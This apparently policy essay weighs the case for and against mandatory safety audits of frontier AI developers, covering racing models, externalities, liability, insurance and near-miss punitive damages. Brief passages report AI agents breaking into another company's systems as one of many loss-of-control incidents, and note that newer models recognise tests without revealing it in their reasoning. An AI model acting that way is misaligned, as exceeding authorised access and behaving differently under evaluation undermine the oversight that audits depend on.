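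Brundage and colleagues expect something similar in frontier AI, where careless developers can make the same claims as careful ones at lower cost. Suppose customers would pay $100 a month for a model they knew was secure and $80 for one they knew wasn't, and security costs the developer $15 a month per customer. Security is worth the cost, since customers value it at $20. But if customers can't tell the two models apart, a developer that drops security saves $15 and loses no sales. Its rivals do the same, customers come to expect insecure models, and the price settles at $80. An audit that customers trust would let a careful developer charge $100 again.

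Audits suit this problem well because ignorance causes it and audits provide knowledge. But the same reasoning weakens the case for requiring them. In the example, a careful developer would earn an extra $5 per customer by volunteering for a trusted audit, so it would have reason to volunteer if the audit cost less than that. Customers could then infer that companies that refused were less careful.

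Brundage and colleagues give two reasons to include every developer in audits. First, audits always cost something, so responsible developers that volunteer could be at a disadvantage, though only where customers don't pay enough extra for an audited product to cover the cost. Second, an accident at one company can set back a whole industry, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. A careless developer does not pay for the sales its rivals lose, which is itself an externality, and the rivals can't easily recover those losses from it.

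Even informed customers may get too little safety because they bargain separately. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its model in a chatbot. The agencies suffer if the chatbot gives bad advice, so they value a safer model. But each negotiates its own fee, and the provider pays the full cost of safety training while capturing only part of its value. Together, the agencies might be willing to pay for more training, but separate negotiations do not lead to it.

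Competition does not always reduce safety in Tsoy's model. The agencies compete to have the safer chatbot, and they generally spend more on their own safety training than would maximise the industry's profits. The model covers toxic replies and unqualified advice, but excludes catastrophic risk.

Customers mostly pay for their own safety. A law firm may pay more for a model that keeps its files confidential, but it is unlikely to pay much to stop a different user from attacking a hospital abroad with the same model. Better information for customers could therefore solve most of the problem of hidden quality but leave most of Pigou's problem, unpriced harm to third parties, unsolved.

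### Rivals who penalise the careful developer

A developer might want to take more care but feel unable to. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that everyone gets zero after a disaster, so a team that cuts safety also risks its own prize.

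Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to a loser, where e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. If the leader chooses safety S, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level just below S − d, and its expected payoff is then about S − d. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − e)·S. It will therefore cut safety and overtake unless

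S − d ≤ (1 − e)·S, which means S ≤ d/e

To stay ahead, the leader can choose a safety level no higher than its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, it chooses a safety level of 0.5 and accepts an even chance of disaster. The leader's expected payoff is 0.5 and the runner-up's is 0.3. If a law forced both to choose full safety, those payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.6. Both would gain, though neither could safely move first. Developers therefore have a respectable reason to support a mandate that also binds their rivals, though they have less respectable reasons too.

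*Racing to the precipice* finds that the danger increases with more teams, more enmity between them, and, surprisingly, more information about rivals. A team that knows exactly how close its competitors are knows how much safety it must give up. If so, a mandate to publish detailed findings about capabilities could make the race worse. But Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cites Fudenberg and Koh's contrary finding that developers have more trouble agreeing to slow down when they can hide their capabilities. The theory does not settle how much auditors should tell a developer's rivals.

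Gan also tries to separate the effect of the race from that of Pigou's externality. In Gan's model, three labs choose how much computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Each gains from arriving early, and each counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates for all three. The labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research, the same period would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1 percent. Removing the contest for first place would close over 90 percent of the gap between those probabilities, even if each lab still ignored the danger to the others.

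The race seems far more important than the externality, but their effects overlap. Gan's averages imply that making each lab bear the full risk while the race continued would close about 60 percent of the gap. These figures come from a scenario and are not estimates of actual risk. The model cannot reproduce the assumed pace of the race if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, so it is of little use to readers who think the danger is small.

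Rivals do not always have to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and slowing down are both stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A law could help just by changing those expectations.

Voluntary testing is less likely than a mandate to address harms that developers do not pay for. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) points out that developers can withdraw from voluntary government testing at any time. They are most tempted to withdraw when a test threatens to delay an important release, which is also when the test would most benefit outsiders.

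### From too little safety to required audits

Even if developers take too little care, it doesn't follow that governments should require audits. Finding a weak safeguard doesn't reduce risk until someone strengthens it, and the developer could have spent the audit fee on that work.

Finding a safety problem is sometimes enough to get it fixed. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. An outsider may notice what a close-knit team has missed, or resist a deadline that the company's own safety staff feel pressure to meet. But a developer that fixes a problem as soon as it learns of it probably lacked information or independent judgment. Pigou's problem is different, because a developer that underpays for harm may already know that its safeguards are weak and decide that better ones are not worth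 the money.

To change that decision, somebody has to make the weak safeguard more expensive for the developer. Customers could leave, insurers could raise premiums, a court could award damages, or a regulator could impose a fine. An audit can help any of them act, but it cannot impose these costs itself.

In Tsoy's model, an audit requires the provider to do at least a set amount of safety training. This requirement never lowers total safety investment. A moderate requirement benefits the market whenever the provider's customers also do safety training, but an overly strict one may drive the provider out. These effects depend heavily on the penalty, because Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with fines large enough that nobody breaks the rule. A minimum amount of training backed by a large fine would change behaviour in much the same way whoever measured the training.

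Sexton similarly argues that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public and should do the same for the most powerful AI models. That is a fair description of medicines and nuclear power, but American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, and the regulator tests cars afterwards and can order recalls. Cars are therefore subject to binding standards without a required independent audit before sale. Sexton wants more than an audit. He complains that neither the Great American AI Act nor the FRONTIER Act would require anyone to decide, before release, whether to block a model.

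#### Keeping promises and promising enough

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), separates compliance checks, which test whether a developer follows its own framework, from adequacy checks, which test whether the framework meets minimum federal standards. ARI would eventually let private auditors do much of the compliance work but would never delegate adequacy, which it regards as a matter of public policy.

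Suppose the developer in the illustration undergoes a compliance audit like the one in Illinois, and its framework commits it to spending $35 million on care, the amount it would have chosen anyway. The auditor confirms the spending and issues a favourable, accurate report, but the yearly risk is still 0.5 percent, ten times the best level.

A compliance audit does more good when a developer has promised more than it intends to do. If the same company had publicly committed to spending $100 million to reassure its critics but was spending $35 million, an audit backed by a sufficient penalty would make it spend the full amount. The risk would fall to about 0.14 percent, and the total cost to society would fall by about $300 million a year. This would achieve most of the possible gain without any government standard. Developers do seem to break promises at times. The *International AI Safety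 Report 2026* cites a study that found developers had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

But the developer wrote the commitment and can rewrite it. Once breaking a commitment becomes expensive, a company has a reason to commit to less or use vaguer words. Customers and journalists might notice a weaker framework, which could deter a company with a reputation to protect but would do little to deter one that sells mainly on price or speed. ARI proposes a federal minimum that regulators update regularly, with each version requiring at least as large a margin of safety as the last.

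An audit of safety effort would also not limit how fast labs race. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories accept audits but no limit on how fast they develop. Audits could lower the risk by increasing safety effort, but each lab would gain as much as before from speeding up. Even if every lab raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall only from 75 to 53.6 percent. In practice, an audit that could delay a release would slow developers somewhat, so this finding applies mainly to audits without that power.

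The advocates generally accept that audits are not enough on their own. Brundage and colleagues write that there must be meaningful standards to audit against and strong incentives to comply with them. ARI wants binding federal standards, and Sexton wants the power to refuse a release. Taken together, their arguments support a law that sets a standard and uses audits to enforce it much more than they support one that requires an audit but leaves the standard to the developer.

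#### What verification makes possible later

A tax on pollution, as Pigou proposed, works only if someone can measure the pollution, and governments can currently measure very little of what happens inside an AI company. A legislature that tried to write a detailed standard today would have to guess which precautions developers already take and which of them work. Under ARI's plan, findings from examinations would inform the next round of standards. So even if an early audit of a developer's own promises made nobody safer in its first year, it could be worth having for the information it provides.

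Audit evidence could also improve emergency decisions. In June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide. According to Sexton, officials acted after another company told them of a way around the model's guardrails, without any systematic finding that Fable was more dangerous than its rivals. If governments will intervene anyway, developers and the public are better off when officials have an independent report to consult.

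Audits may help the courts even more. Someone who sues a developer for negligence must show that it failed to take reasonable care, and most of the evidence is inside the company. A signed audit report from before the accident, listing weaknesses the developer had not corrected, could make the case much easier to prove. Suppose this raised the share of the loss that the developer in the illustration expects to pay from 10 to 25 percent. Its spending on care would rise from $35 million to $80 million, and the total cost to society would fall by about $254 million a year, without any regulator setting a standard.

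Audits could also weaken a developer's incentive to take care. Brundage and colleagues count it as an advantage that a credible audit helps companies that adopt AI show they took reasonable care. If courts let a developer use a shallow audit as a similar defence, the developer will expect to pay less. If its expected share fell to 5 percent, the developer in the illustration would stop buying care altogether, and the mandate would have made matters worse. ARI guards against this by providing that no examination result creates immunity or a presumption against liability.

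A mandate without a standard is best seen as an investment. The developer pays for audits now, and the public benefits if legislators, regulators and courts later use what the auditors find. Waiting would slow auditors in gaining experience, because they need clients first and ARI says that no healthy market for independent verification exists yet. But for the public to benefit, the findings must reach people who can act on them. In Illinois, officials may see only redacted reports, and the state has not told them to write a standard from what they learn.

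## The case against a mandate: burdens without matching safety

Illinois will require large developers to pay for an audit every year from 2028, whether or not anyone acts on the findings. Opponents of audit mandates argue that the burden is certain, while the safety benefit depends on standards nobody has agreed on and on officials who may never use the results. Many of them would accept some form of federal oversight, so it helps to ask whether an objection applies to any mandate, only to a badly designed one, or only to having a different one in each of the fifty states.

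### One mandate or fifty

Trade associations and libertarian think tanks put much of their effort into opposing fifty different sets of state rules. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports a December debate in which Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), called for a consistent national standard. He warned that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most and could lead some services to withdraw from states where complying is too difficult. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute thinks a federal framework could benefit both consumers and industry, provided it replaces state law. Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, calls a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

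The evidence for this comes mostly from other fields. More than 20 states have comprehensive privacy laws, and Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) argues that the differences between these laws burden small firms most, because they have fewer sales over which to spread fixed costs. But a company large enough to need an audit in Illinois can spread such costs fairly easily.

Only Illinois has enacted a required audit of frontier developers, so they do not yet face conflicting state audit rules. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) counts more than 1,800 AI bills in 46 state legislatures by July 2026. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, says the California, New York and Illinois laws appear to be intentionally coordinated. Jeremy Kudon, who runs the startup coalition American Innovators Network, worried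 that changes like the Illinois audit clause could upset the common standard that companies want, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). His case would be stronger if a second state required a different audit, though states could avoid that problem by accepting each other's audits.

### The Trump administration's position

The Trump administration has opposed state rules much weaker than an audit mandate. Utah's HB 286 would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents, but its main duties did not include an audit. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The administration wants one national framework instead of state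 mandates, and an executive order of June 2026 set up a formally voluntary testing programme for frontier models.

That month the administration went well beyond voluntary testing when it forced Anthropic to suspend Fable and reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the administration lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Dean Ball, who helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, argues in *What Should Be Done* that the programme had become a licensing regime, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. Londoño (2026) is similarly critical in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, whose title suggests that the approach might be worse than an "FDA for AI", meaning an agency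 that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

The events of June suggest that without an audit law, developers might get unwritten rules that officials change at short notice, rather than the light regulation that opponents usually compare with such a law. Ball concludes that the government should not leave developers alone. *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* rejects licensing because it would concentrate too much power in one body, and proposes that the private sector do much of the work of verifying safety claims. That is close to an audit regime, though it need not be compulsory.

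### No agreed standard to audit against

TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, has objected for years that audits lack standards. *Required Evaluations* (2024), from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, records TechNet's view that requiring independent AI audits was premature. In May 2026, TechNet representative Ninia Linero told an Illinois committee that the state would be requiring private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Schruers also wants lawmakers to define first what an audit measures and against which standards, and he suggests drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

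One auditor might consider a safeguard adequate if it stops 95 percent of dangerous requests, while another might require 99.9 percent. Without an agreed standard, neither is clearly wrong, and the developer can hire the more lenient one. Auditors who fear blame for a bad judgment also have reason to stick to what they can document, such as whether a committee met or a manager signed a form. The developer then pays for a check of its paperwork that may not make it any safer.

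Daniel Didech, the Illinois bill's sponsor in the House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits. His reply addresses who would do the audits more fully than what they would measure. A Korea Times commentary, *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), expresses less confidence in both kinds of firm. Accounting firms know how to check a company against written controls but have not yet built expertise in frontier models into their methods. Specialist AI laboratories have that expertise, but they test models and do not certify compliance.

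The commentary nonetheless defends the law, arguing that professions often form in response to a new danger. An insurance investigator founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical products when faulty ones were burning down buildings. After the crash of 1929, Congress passed securities laws that built up the auditing profession. These precedents only partly support the Illinois law. Underwriters Laboratories began without a legal mandate, and the United States already had professional accountants when Congress acted in 1933, whereas Illinois is requiring audits at a much earlier stage in the profession's development.

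There is still a good argument for putting the law first. Standard-setters have little reason to hurry if nobody has to use their standards, and NTIA concluded that required evaluations, where warranted, encourage stronger evaluation systems. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* similarly argues that New York regulators would have to write minimum criteria for adequate safety, and that the law must require the assessment before they do. But the timetable has to leave time for that work. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, which reads as a list of obligations, as "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites".

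The lack of a national standard is a much more serious objection to adequacy audits than to compliance audits. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised without such a standard, but needs one to decide whether those tests were enough. Illinois has asked only for compliance audits, and its legislators delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. The missing standard is therefore a reason to phase a mandate in and to expect little from the first audits. It would be a reason to reject mandates only if standards could never catch up with the technology.

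### Unpriced benefits of innovation

Although developers don't pay for all the harm they cause, they also collect only part of the value they create. If a model helps a chemist design a better battery, the chemist's employer, its customers and competitors who learn from the design may all gain, while the developer receives a subscription fee. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimated that innovators captured only about 2.2 percent of the total value of technological advances in the United States between 1948 and 2001, and that consumers received most of the rest.

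People tend to innovate too little because most of the benefits go to others, so a mandate that discourages innovation could worsen an existing shortage. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, adds that innovation is cumulative, so slower progress today also slows later progress. Londoño argues in the Washington Examiner that rigid rules could "smother a fast-moving technology before its benefits are fully understood" and urges the administration to keep its light touch.

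Whether the unpriced benefits offset the unpriced harms depends on the decision. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model that would create a total benefit B and an expected harm H. It keeps a share b of the benefit and pays a share s of the harm. Leaving aside its other costs, it will release the model if

b·B > s·H

whereas society gains from the release if B > H. If b and s are equal, the developer makes the right choice even though it ignores most of the consequences. If b is 2 percent and s is 10 percent, it is too cautious, and will hold back any model whose benefits are less than five times the expected harm. A rule that discouraged releases would then make matters worse, even though developers escape 90 percent of the harm.

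But suppose the developer is deciding whether to spend $10 million on better security, which would reduce expected harm by $40 million without changing or delaying the product. Society would gain $30 million, but the developer would save only $4 million in expected payments, so it has no financial reason to buy the security, however many chemists the model helps. The share b does not affect this decision, and the general benefits of AI do not justify leaving a model's weights poorly protected.

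Many precautions fall somewhere between these cases. If the same $40 million reduction in harm required a week's delay that cost users $60 million in lost benefits, society would be better off without the delay. The argument from unpriced benefits is therefore strongest against a release hold and much weaker against a yearly audit conducted while the developer's products stay on sale, as in Illinois.

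Even a yearly audit uses money that might have gone into new products. At Nordhaus's average ratio of social value to profit, a project that would earn its developer $5 million creates about $227 million of value in total. If a $6 million audit bill leads the developer to cancel the project, society loses all of that value. This is a good reason to exempt small companies. A large developer, however, pays for the audit at the company level, so the bill will seldom lead it to cancel a particular project.

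Frontier AI also may not be undersupplied. Nordhaus's figure is an average across the American economy over half a century, not a measurement of AI. A developer that releases a model a week early may gain partly by taking customers from rivals, which benefits the developer much more than society. In a close race, developers might move too fast even though users receive most of the value. Governments that want more innovation can subsidise research without also tolerating underspending on security.

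### Rules that go out of date

If a law requires a particular audit method, auditors may have to keep using it long after it stops working. In 2024, for example, it might have seemed sensible to require auditors to read a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised a test. Transluce's findings suggest that newer models no longer show such signs, so the required check could now give false reassurance by missing models that recognise tests.

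Compute thresholds can also become outdated. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 training operations today, but Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) review of state bills, critics of California's SB 1047 warned that its threshold might eventually capture routine development while missing smaller, more efficiently trained models. Developers may also count their compute in ways that keep them below the threshold. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares this to bank customers who split up large transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit.

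In *Regulating the Frontier*, John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track (Bailey, 2026). An audit of a developer's own framework is similarly flexible, because when the developer adopts a new method, the auditor checks the new one.

It is therefore hard to criticize the same law both for lacking standards and for setting rules that will become obsolete. Illinois prescribes almost no technical methods, which protects its law from going out of date but also leads TechNet to call the judgments subjective. If legislators wrote detailed tests into the statute to satisfy TechNet, they would face the problem of obsolete rules instead.

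Most recent proposals try to avoid both problems by leaving the details to someone who can revise them. The FRONTIER Act would leave them to licensed verifiers, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out, while Americans for Responsible Innovation would have the government reset its standards on a fixed cycle. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments license private regulators and require companies to buy oversight from them. They argue that legislatures struggle to turn legal aims into technical requirements quickly, but that if industry supplies the standards, nobody accountable to voters makes the value judgments in them. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would have to buy this oversight.

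All these schemes need a competent agency to supervise the people who keep the standards current. Ball was pessimistic about this in June, writing that senior officials had dismissed the new head of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation within days of hiring him, and that the center's remaining staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. If the agency cannot do its job, a flexible law may go out of date almost as quickly as a rigid one.

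The Lawfare article also warns that policy experiments tend to become permanent. A legislature can guard against this with an expiry date, as the Great American AI Act does for its audit duty. But the speed of AI development is also an argument against doing nothing. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, told Keith's panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" when he objected to a proposed three-year federal ban on state AI regulation.

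### Incumbents and auditors who shape the rules

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it can protect them from competition. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board was created in 1938. Established companies have a large stake in the rules and can pay people to influence them, while each member of the public has only a small stake. In an audit regime, auditors too have a stake, because they earn more when the law requires more audits, and those already licensed gain if newcomers find a licence hard to get.

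Some supporters of audits share this worry. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, which wants audits that change what companies do, warned in September of capture and "regulatory moats", meaning legal barriers that protect established companies from new ones. According to the Lawfare article, new AI laws are likely to entrench the companies best able to comply. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a newsletter essay, describes how a shortage of inspectors could have this effect. If only three firms qualify and each appointment takes nine months, the wait can keep a newcomer out as effectively as a ban.

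The main American audit requirements exempt small companies, so they look unlikely to protect large developers such as OpenAI from small new competitors. Kudon complained that the Illinois audit would be an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers, but such startups fall below its threshold of $500 million a year. His members would have more to fear if legislators later lowered the threshold, or if large customers began to demand audits from every supplier.

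The FRONTIER Act could still protect incumbents at larger scales, where a growing challenger would need a licensed verifier. The bill's sponsors seem to have anticipated this. The duty would not take effect until a verifier is available, and the Government Accountability Office would review the verifier market each year for capacity, barriers to entry and independence. Since the ordinary assessment does not hold up releases, a shortage of verifiers would mostly delay assessments while products stayed on sale.

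Capture of the standards themselves seems more likely. Whoever writes them will need evidence and expertise that developers largely control, and developers may support a mandate while making sure it requires little of them. CDT observes that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. Audits would then reassure the public while developers carried on much as before.

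Without a mandate, though, developers have even more influence, since they write their own frameworks and negotiate the terms of any outside testing. The informal talks in June favored companies with access to the White House. Stigler's theory is a reason to have a public body with its own experts set the standards, and to publish enough of the findings for outsiders to notice weak standards. It is an argument against any mandate only if a government can do neither.

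### Work that moves elsewhere

Opponents also doubt that one government can do much about a global technology. Steven Koonin of the Hoover Institution argues in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that governments can feasibly regulate the use of AI within a country, but that structural constraints weaken traditional regulation of its development at the global frontier. AEI's *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (2026) similarly proposes managing risk in the sectors that use AI, and not through model developers alone. But a Carnegie Endowment essay (2025) finds that rules on uses can be just as onerous, and often much more so. They also miss some dangers, since a hospital regulator can do little to stop thieves from copying a model's weights.

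A mandate could increase the danger if it drives work to places with weaker safeguards. Suppose audits cut the risk from work that stays by 20 percent, while work that moves becomes twice as risky. Total risk then rises if more than a sixth of the work moves. Catastrophic harm also crosses borders, so the country with the mandate might still face much of the risk after losing the industry.

A developer cannot avoid the Illinois law by moving its offices, however. Mondaq notes that the act covers any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, which in practice means every major frontier developer. To avoid the law, a company would have to give up its Illinois customers. Schruers's prediction that some services will withdraw is plausible for a small company in a small state, but a leading developer would lose far more by leaving Illinois than an audit is likely to cost. On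 the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to meet the requirements of all three states.

Displacement is a bigger concern with foreign laboratories that have no American business and publish their weights. Illinois could hardly collect a fine from one. A mandate would not itself make such a laboratory more dangerous, but audits that slowed its American rivals could help it catch up. A yearly compliance audit that delays no release would shrink the American lead only a little, but holding every new model for several months could erase most of it.

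## The case for other tools: liability, insurance, incentives and government testing

Someone can accept that developers do not pay for all the harm they cause and still think an audit mandate is the wrong remedy. The most direct answer would be to make developers pay, through the courts or insurance premiums. Governments could also reward careful developers with contracts or legal protection, or test the models themselves. Most of these tools need something like an audit to work well, though not all of them depend on a law requiring one.

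### Lawsuits after harm or rules before it

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability applies after an accident, and a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Regulation sets rules the developer must follow beforehand. Shavell thought the choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether whoever caused the harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

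A developer usually knows more than a regulator about its own models and about the cost of each precaution. This is an argument for liability, because liability lets the developer choose its precautions, while a regulator might insist on an expensive safeguard that does little. The developer's knowledge advantage is probably smaller in frontier AI than in most industries, because developers do not fully understand their models, and government testers have found problems that developers missed. The argument is also stronger against a detailed safety code than against an audit, since a compliance audit like the one in Illinois leaves the choice of precautions to the developer and passes some of its knowledge to outsiders.

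The ability to pay matters because a court cannot collect more than a developer owns. Lawyers use the term "judgment-proof" for a party that could not pay the full damages. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that costs other people $100 billion, and could halve that chance for $400 million a year. The precaution would benefit society, because it would prevent $500 million a year in expected harm. But the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so the precaution would save it only $100 million a year, and the developer will not pay for it. Doubling the damages would not change this, because the developer couldn't pay the original sum.

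Whether a richer developer takes the precaution can depend on the liability rule that courts apply. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm however careful it was. With $50 billion in assets, it would save $250 million a year by taking the precaution, and would still decline. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts would accept the precaution as reasonable care, taking it removes the whole expected payment of $500 million a year, so the developer will take it. But courts would find it difficult to work out which precautions a developer took and which it should have taken, because the technology has no settled safety standards.

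The risk that a company can't pay the damages it owes mainly concerns smaller companies and the very largest disasters, since there is little evidence that the major developers are in that position. A rich company can also put risky work in a subsidiary with few assets of its own.

Even a developer that could pay may never face a lawsuit. Shavell noted that victims often do not sue over diffuse, delayed or untraceable harm, which AI can easily cause. If investigators trace an attack on a hospital to a stolen model, the hospital may still have to prove that the developer's security was negligent. Liability works much better when a chatbot gives one customer harmful advice and the conversation log still exists.

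Liability often costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after someone is hurt, whereas a regulator supervises safe and dangerous companies alike. Suppose a lawsuit costs $50 million to fight and arises once every 20 years, an average of $2.5 million a year. Annual audits of ten developers would cost more than that if each audit cost over $250,000. But this saving is small compared with the expected harm from a $100 billion disaster, which is $1 billion a year if the disaster has even a 1 percent chance of happening each year.

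Shavell's considerations therefore favour liability for ordinary harms, where the victim can identify a developer that is able to pay, and rules for rare disasters and harm that nobody can trace. His companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), shows that using both can do better than using either alone. The regulator can then set a lower minimum standard, because liability gives some companies a reason to exceed it. This supports combining a modest audit requirement with ordinary liability, and it weighs against giving audited companies immunity.

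### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed a way to make developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that when a developer causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, courts should make it compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages that reflect the catastrophic risk it took. Weil would also hold developers strictly liable by treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity.

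Suppose a developer has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion more than the developer could pay. The expected unpaid harm is $100 million a year. The same kind of failure has a 10 percent chance each year of causing a near miss. If courts add $1 billion in punitive damages for each near miss, the developer expects to pay an extra $100 million a year, which equals the expected unpaid harm. A precaution that halved the chance of both events would save the developer $50 million a year in expected punitive damages and would also prevent $50 million a year in expected unpaid harm.

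However, the developer could save the same $50 million by preventing only the small accidents. It might, for instance, keep its agents off hospital networks but do nothing to reduce the chance that a model escapes its control. Weil therefore wants awards to be largest where the precautions that would have prevented the injury would also have most reduced the catastrophic risk.

Courts would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If the true chance of catastrophe in the example were 0.01 percent, the right award would be $100 million instead of $1 billion, and two competent experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten. American law is another obstacle. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court held that few awards far above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would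 be constitutional. The $1 billion award would be 100 times the compensation for a $10 million injury. The Court has sometimes considered potential as well as actual harm, which could support Weil's proposal, but a statute would be a safer basis for it.

A court could already test Weil's proposal on real incidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, describing the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court that followed Weil would have to decide how close any of them came to a catastrophe. The company would hold most of the evidence, and heavy penalties for near misses would give developers a strong reason not to record them. Weil's proposal would therefore work much better if developers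 had to report incidents and an auditor checked their records.

### How insurance could price the risk

With insurance, a developer pays for risk before anything goes wrong. Suppose an insurer agrees to pay $10 billion if a certain kind of accident happens, and estimates the chance at 1 percent a year. It will charge at least $100 million a year. If better security halves the chance, the insurer can immediately cut the developer's premium by about $50 million. An insurer can also refuse cover until the developer fixes a fault, much as insurers of steam boilers have inspected their customers' equipment since the nineteenth century.

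An insurer has to be able to tell careful developers from careless ones. If it can't, both pay the same premium, and a developer whose losses are insured has less reason to take care, a problem economists call moral hazard. So the insurer needs to inspect its customers or hire an auditor to do so. Because it loses money if the audit is too shallow, it has more reason to demand a thorough one than a developer that only wants a certificate does. A legislature could therefore require insurance and let insurers decide what audits they need.

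The legislature would probably have to require the insurance, because a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy enough of it. The developer with $20 billion in assets expects to lose $200 million a year from the possible accident, while an insurer would charge at least $1 billion a year to cover the full $100 billion. Most of that premium would cover harm to other people that the developer could not pay for itself. Shavell made this point in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

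Even compulsory insurance has trouble with catastrophes. Insurers usually set premiums from records of past claims, and no such records exist for AI disasters. They also rely on their customers' losses being mostly independent. An insurer of 1,000 unrelated businesses, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $10 million, pays about $100 million in a typical year and very rarely more than $200 million. But if all 1,000 use the same AI model and the danger is a single flaw in that model, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century. The average cost is the same, but the insurer always needs access to $10 billion to avoid going bankrupt if the flaw causes losses.

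An insurer can protect itself by limiting what it will pay, but the limit also weakens its incentive to prevent the worst damage. If it pays at most $10 billion, it loses the same amount in a $100 billion accident as in a $10 billion one, so it has no reason to pay for inspections that would only reduce damage above $10 billion.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers accidents at American nuclear reactors, offers a partial solution. Reactor operators buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, they all contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care whether the others are safe. A similar pool might suit frontier developers, since there are few of them and an accident at one could hurt the rest. But the act also caps the industry's liability. A similar cap for AI would leave any harm above it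 unpriced, including in the largest disasters, which are the main reason many people want audits.

### Audits as a condition of government contracts

A government can make audits a condition of its contracts, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, rather than require them of every developer. The developer in the earlier illustration would be about $70 million a year worse off if it raised its spending on care from $35 million to the best level of $150 million. It would accept a contract requiring that level only if the contract brought in more than $70 million a year in profit after paying for the audit. The US government might offer that much to a leading developer, but few state governments could.

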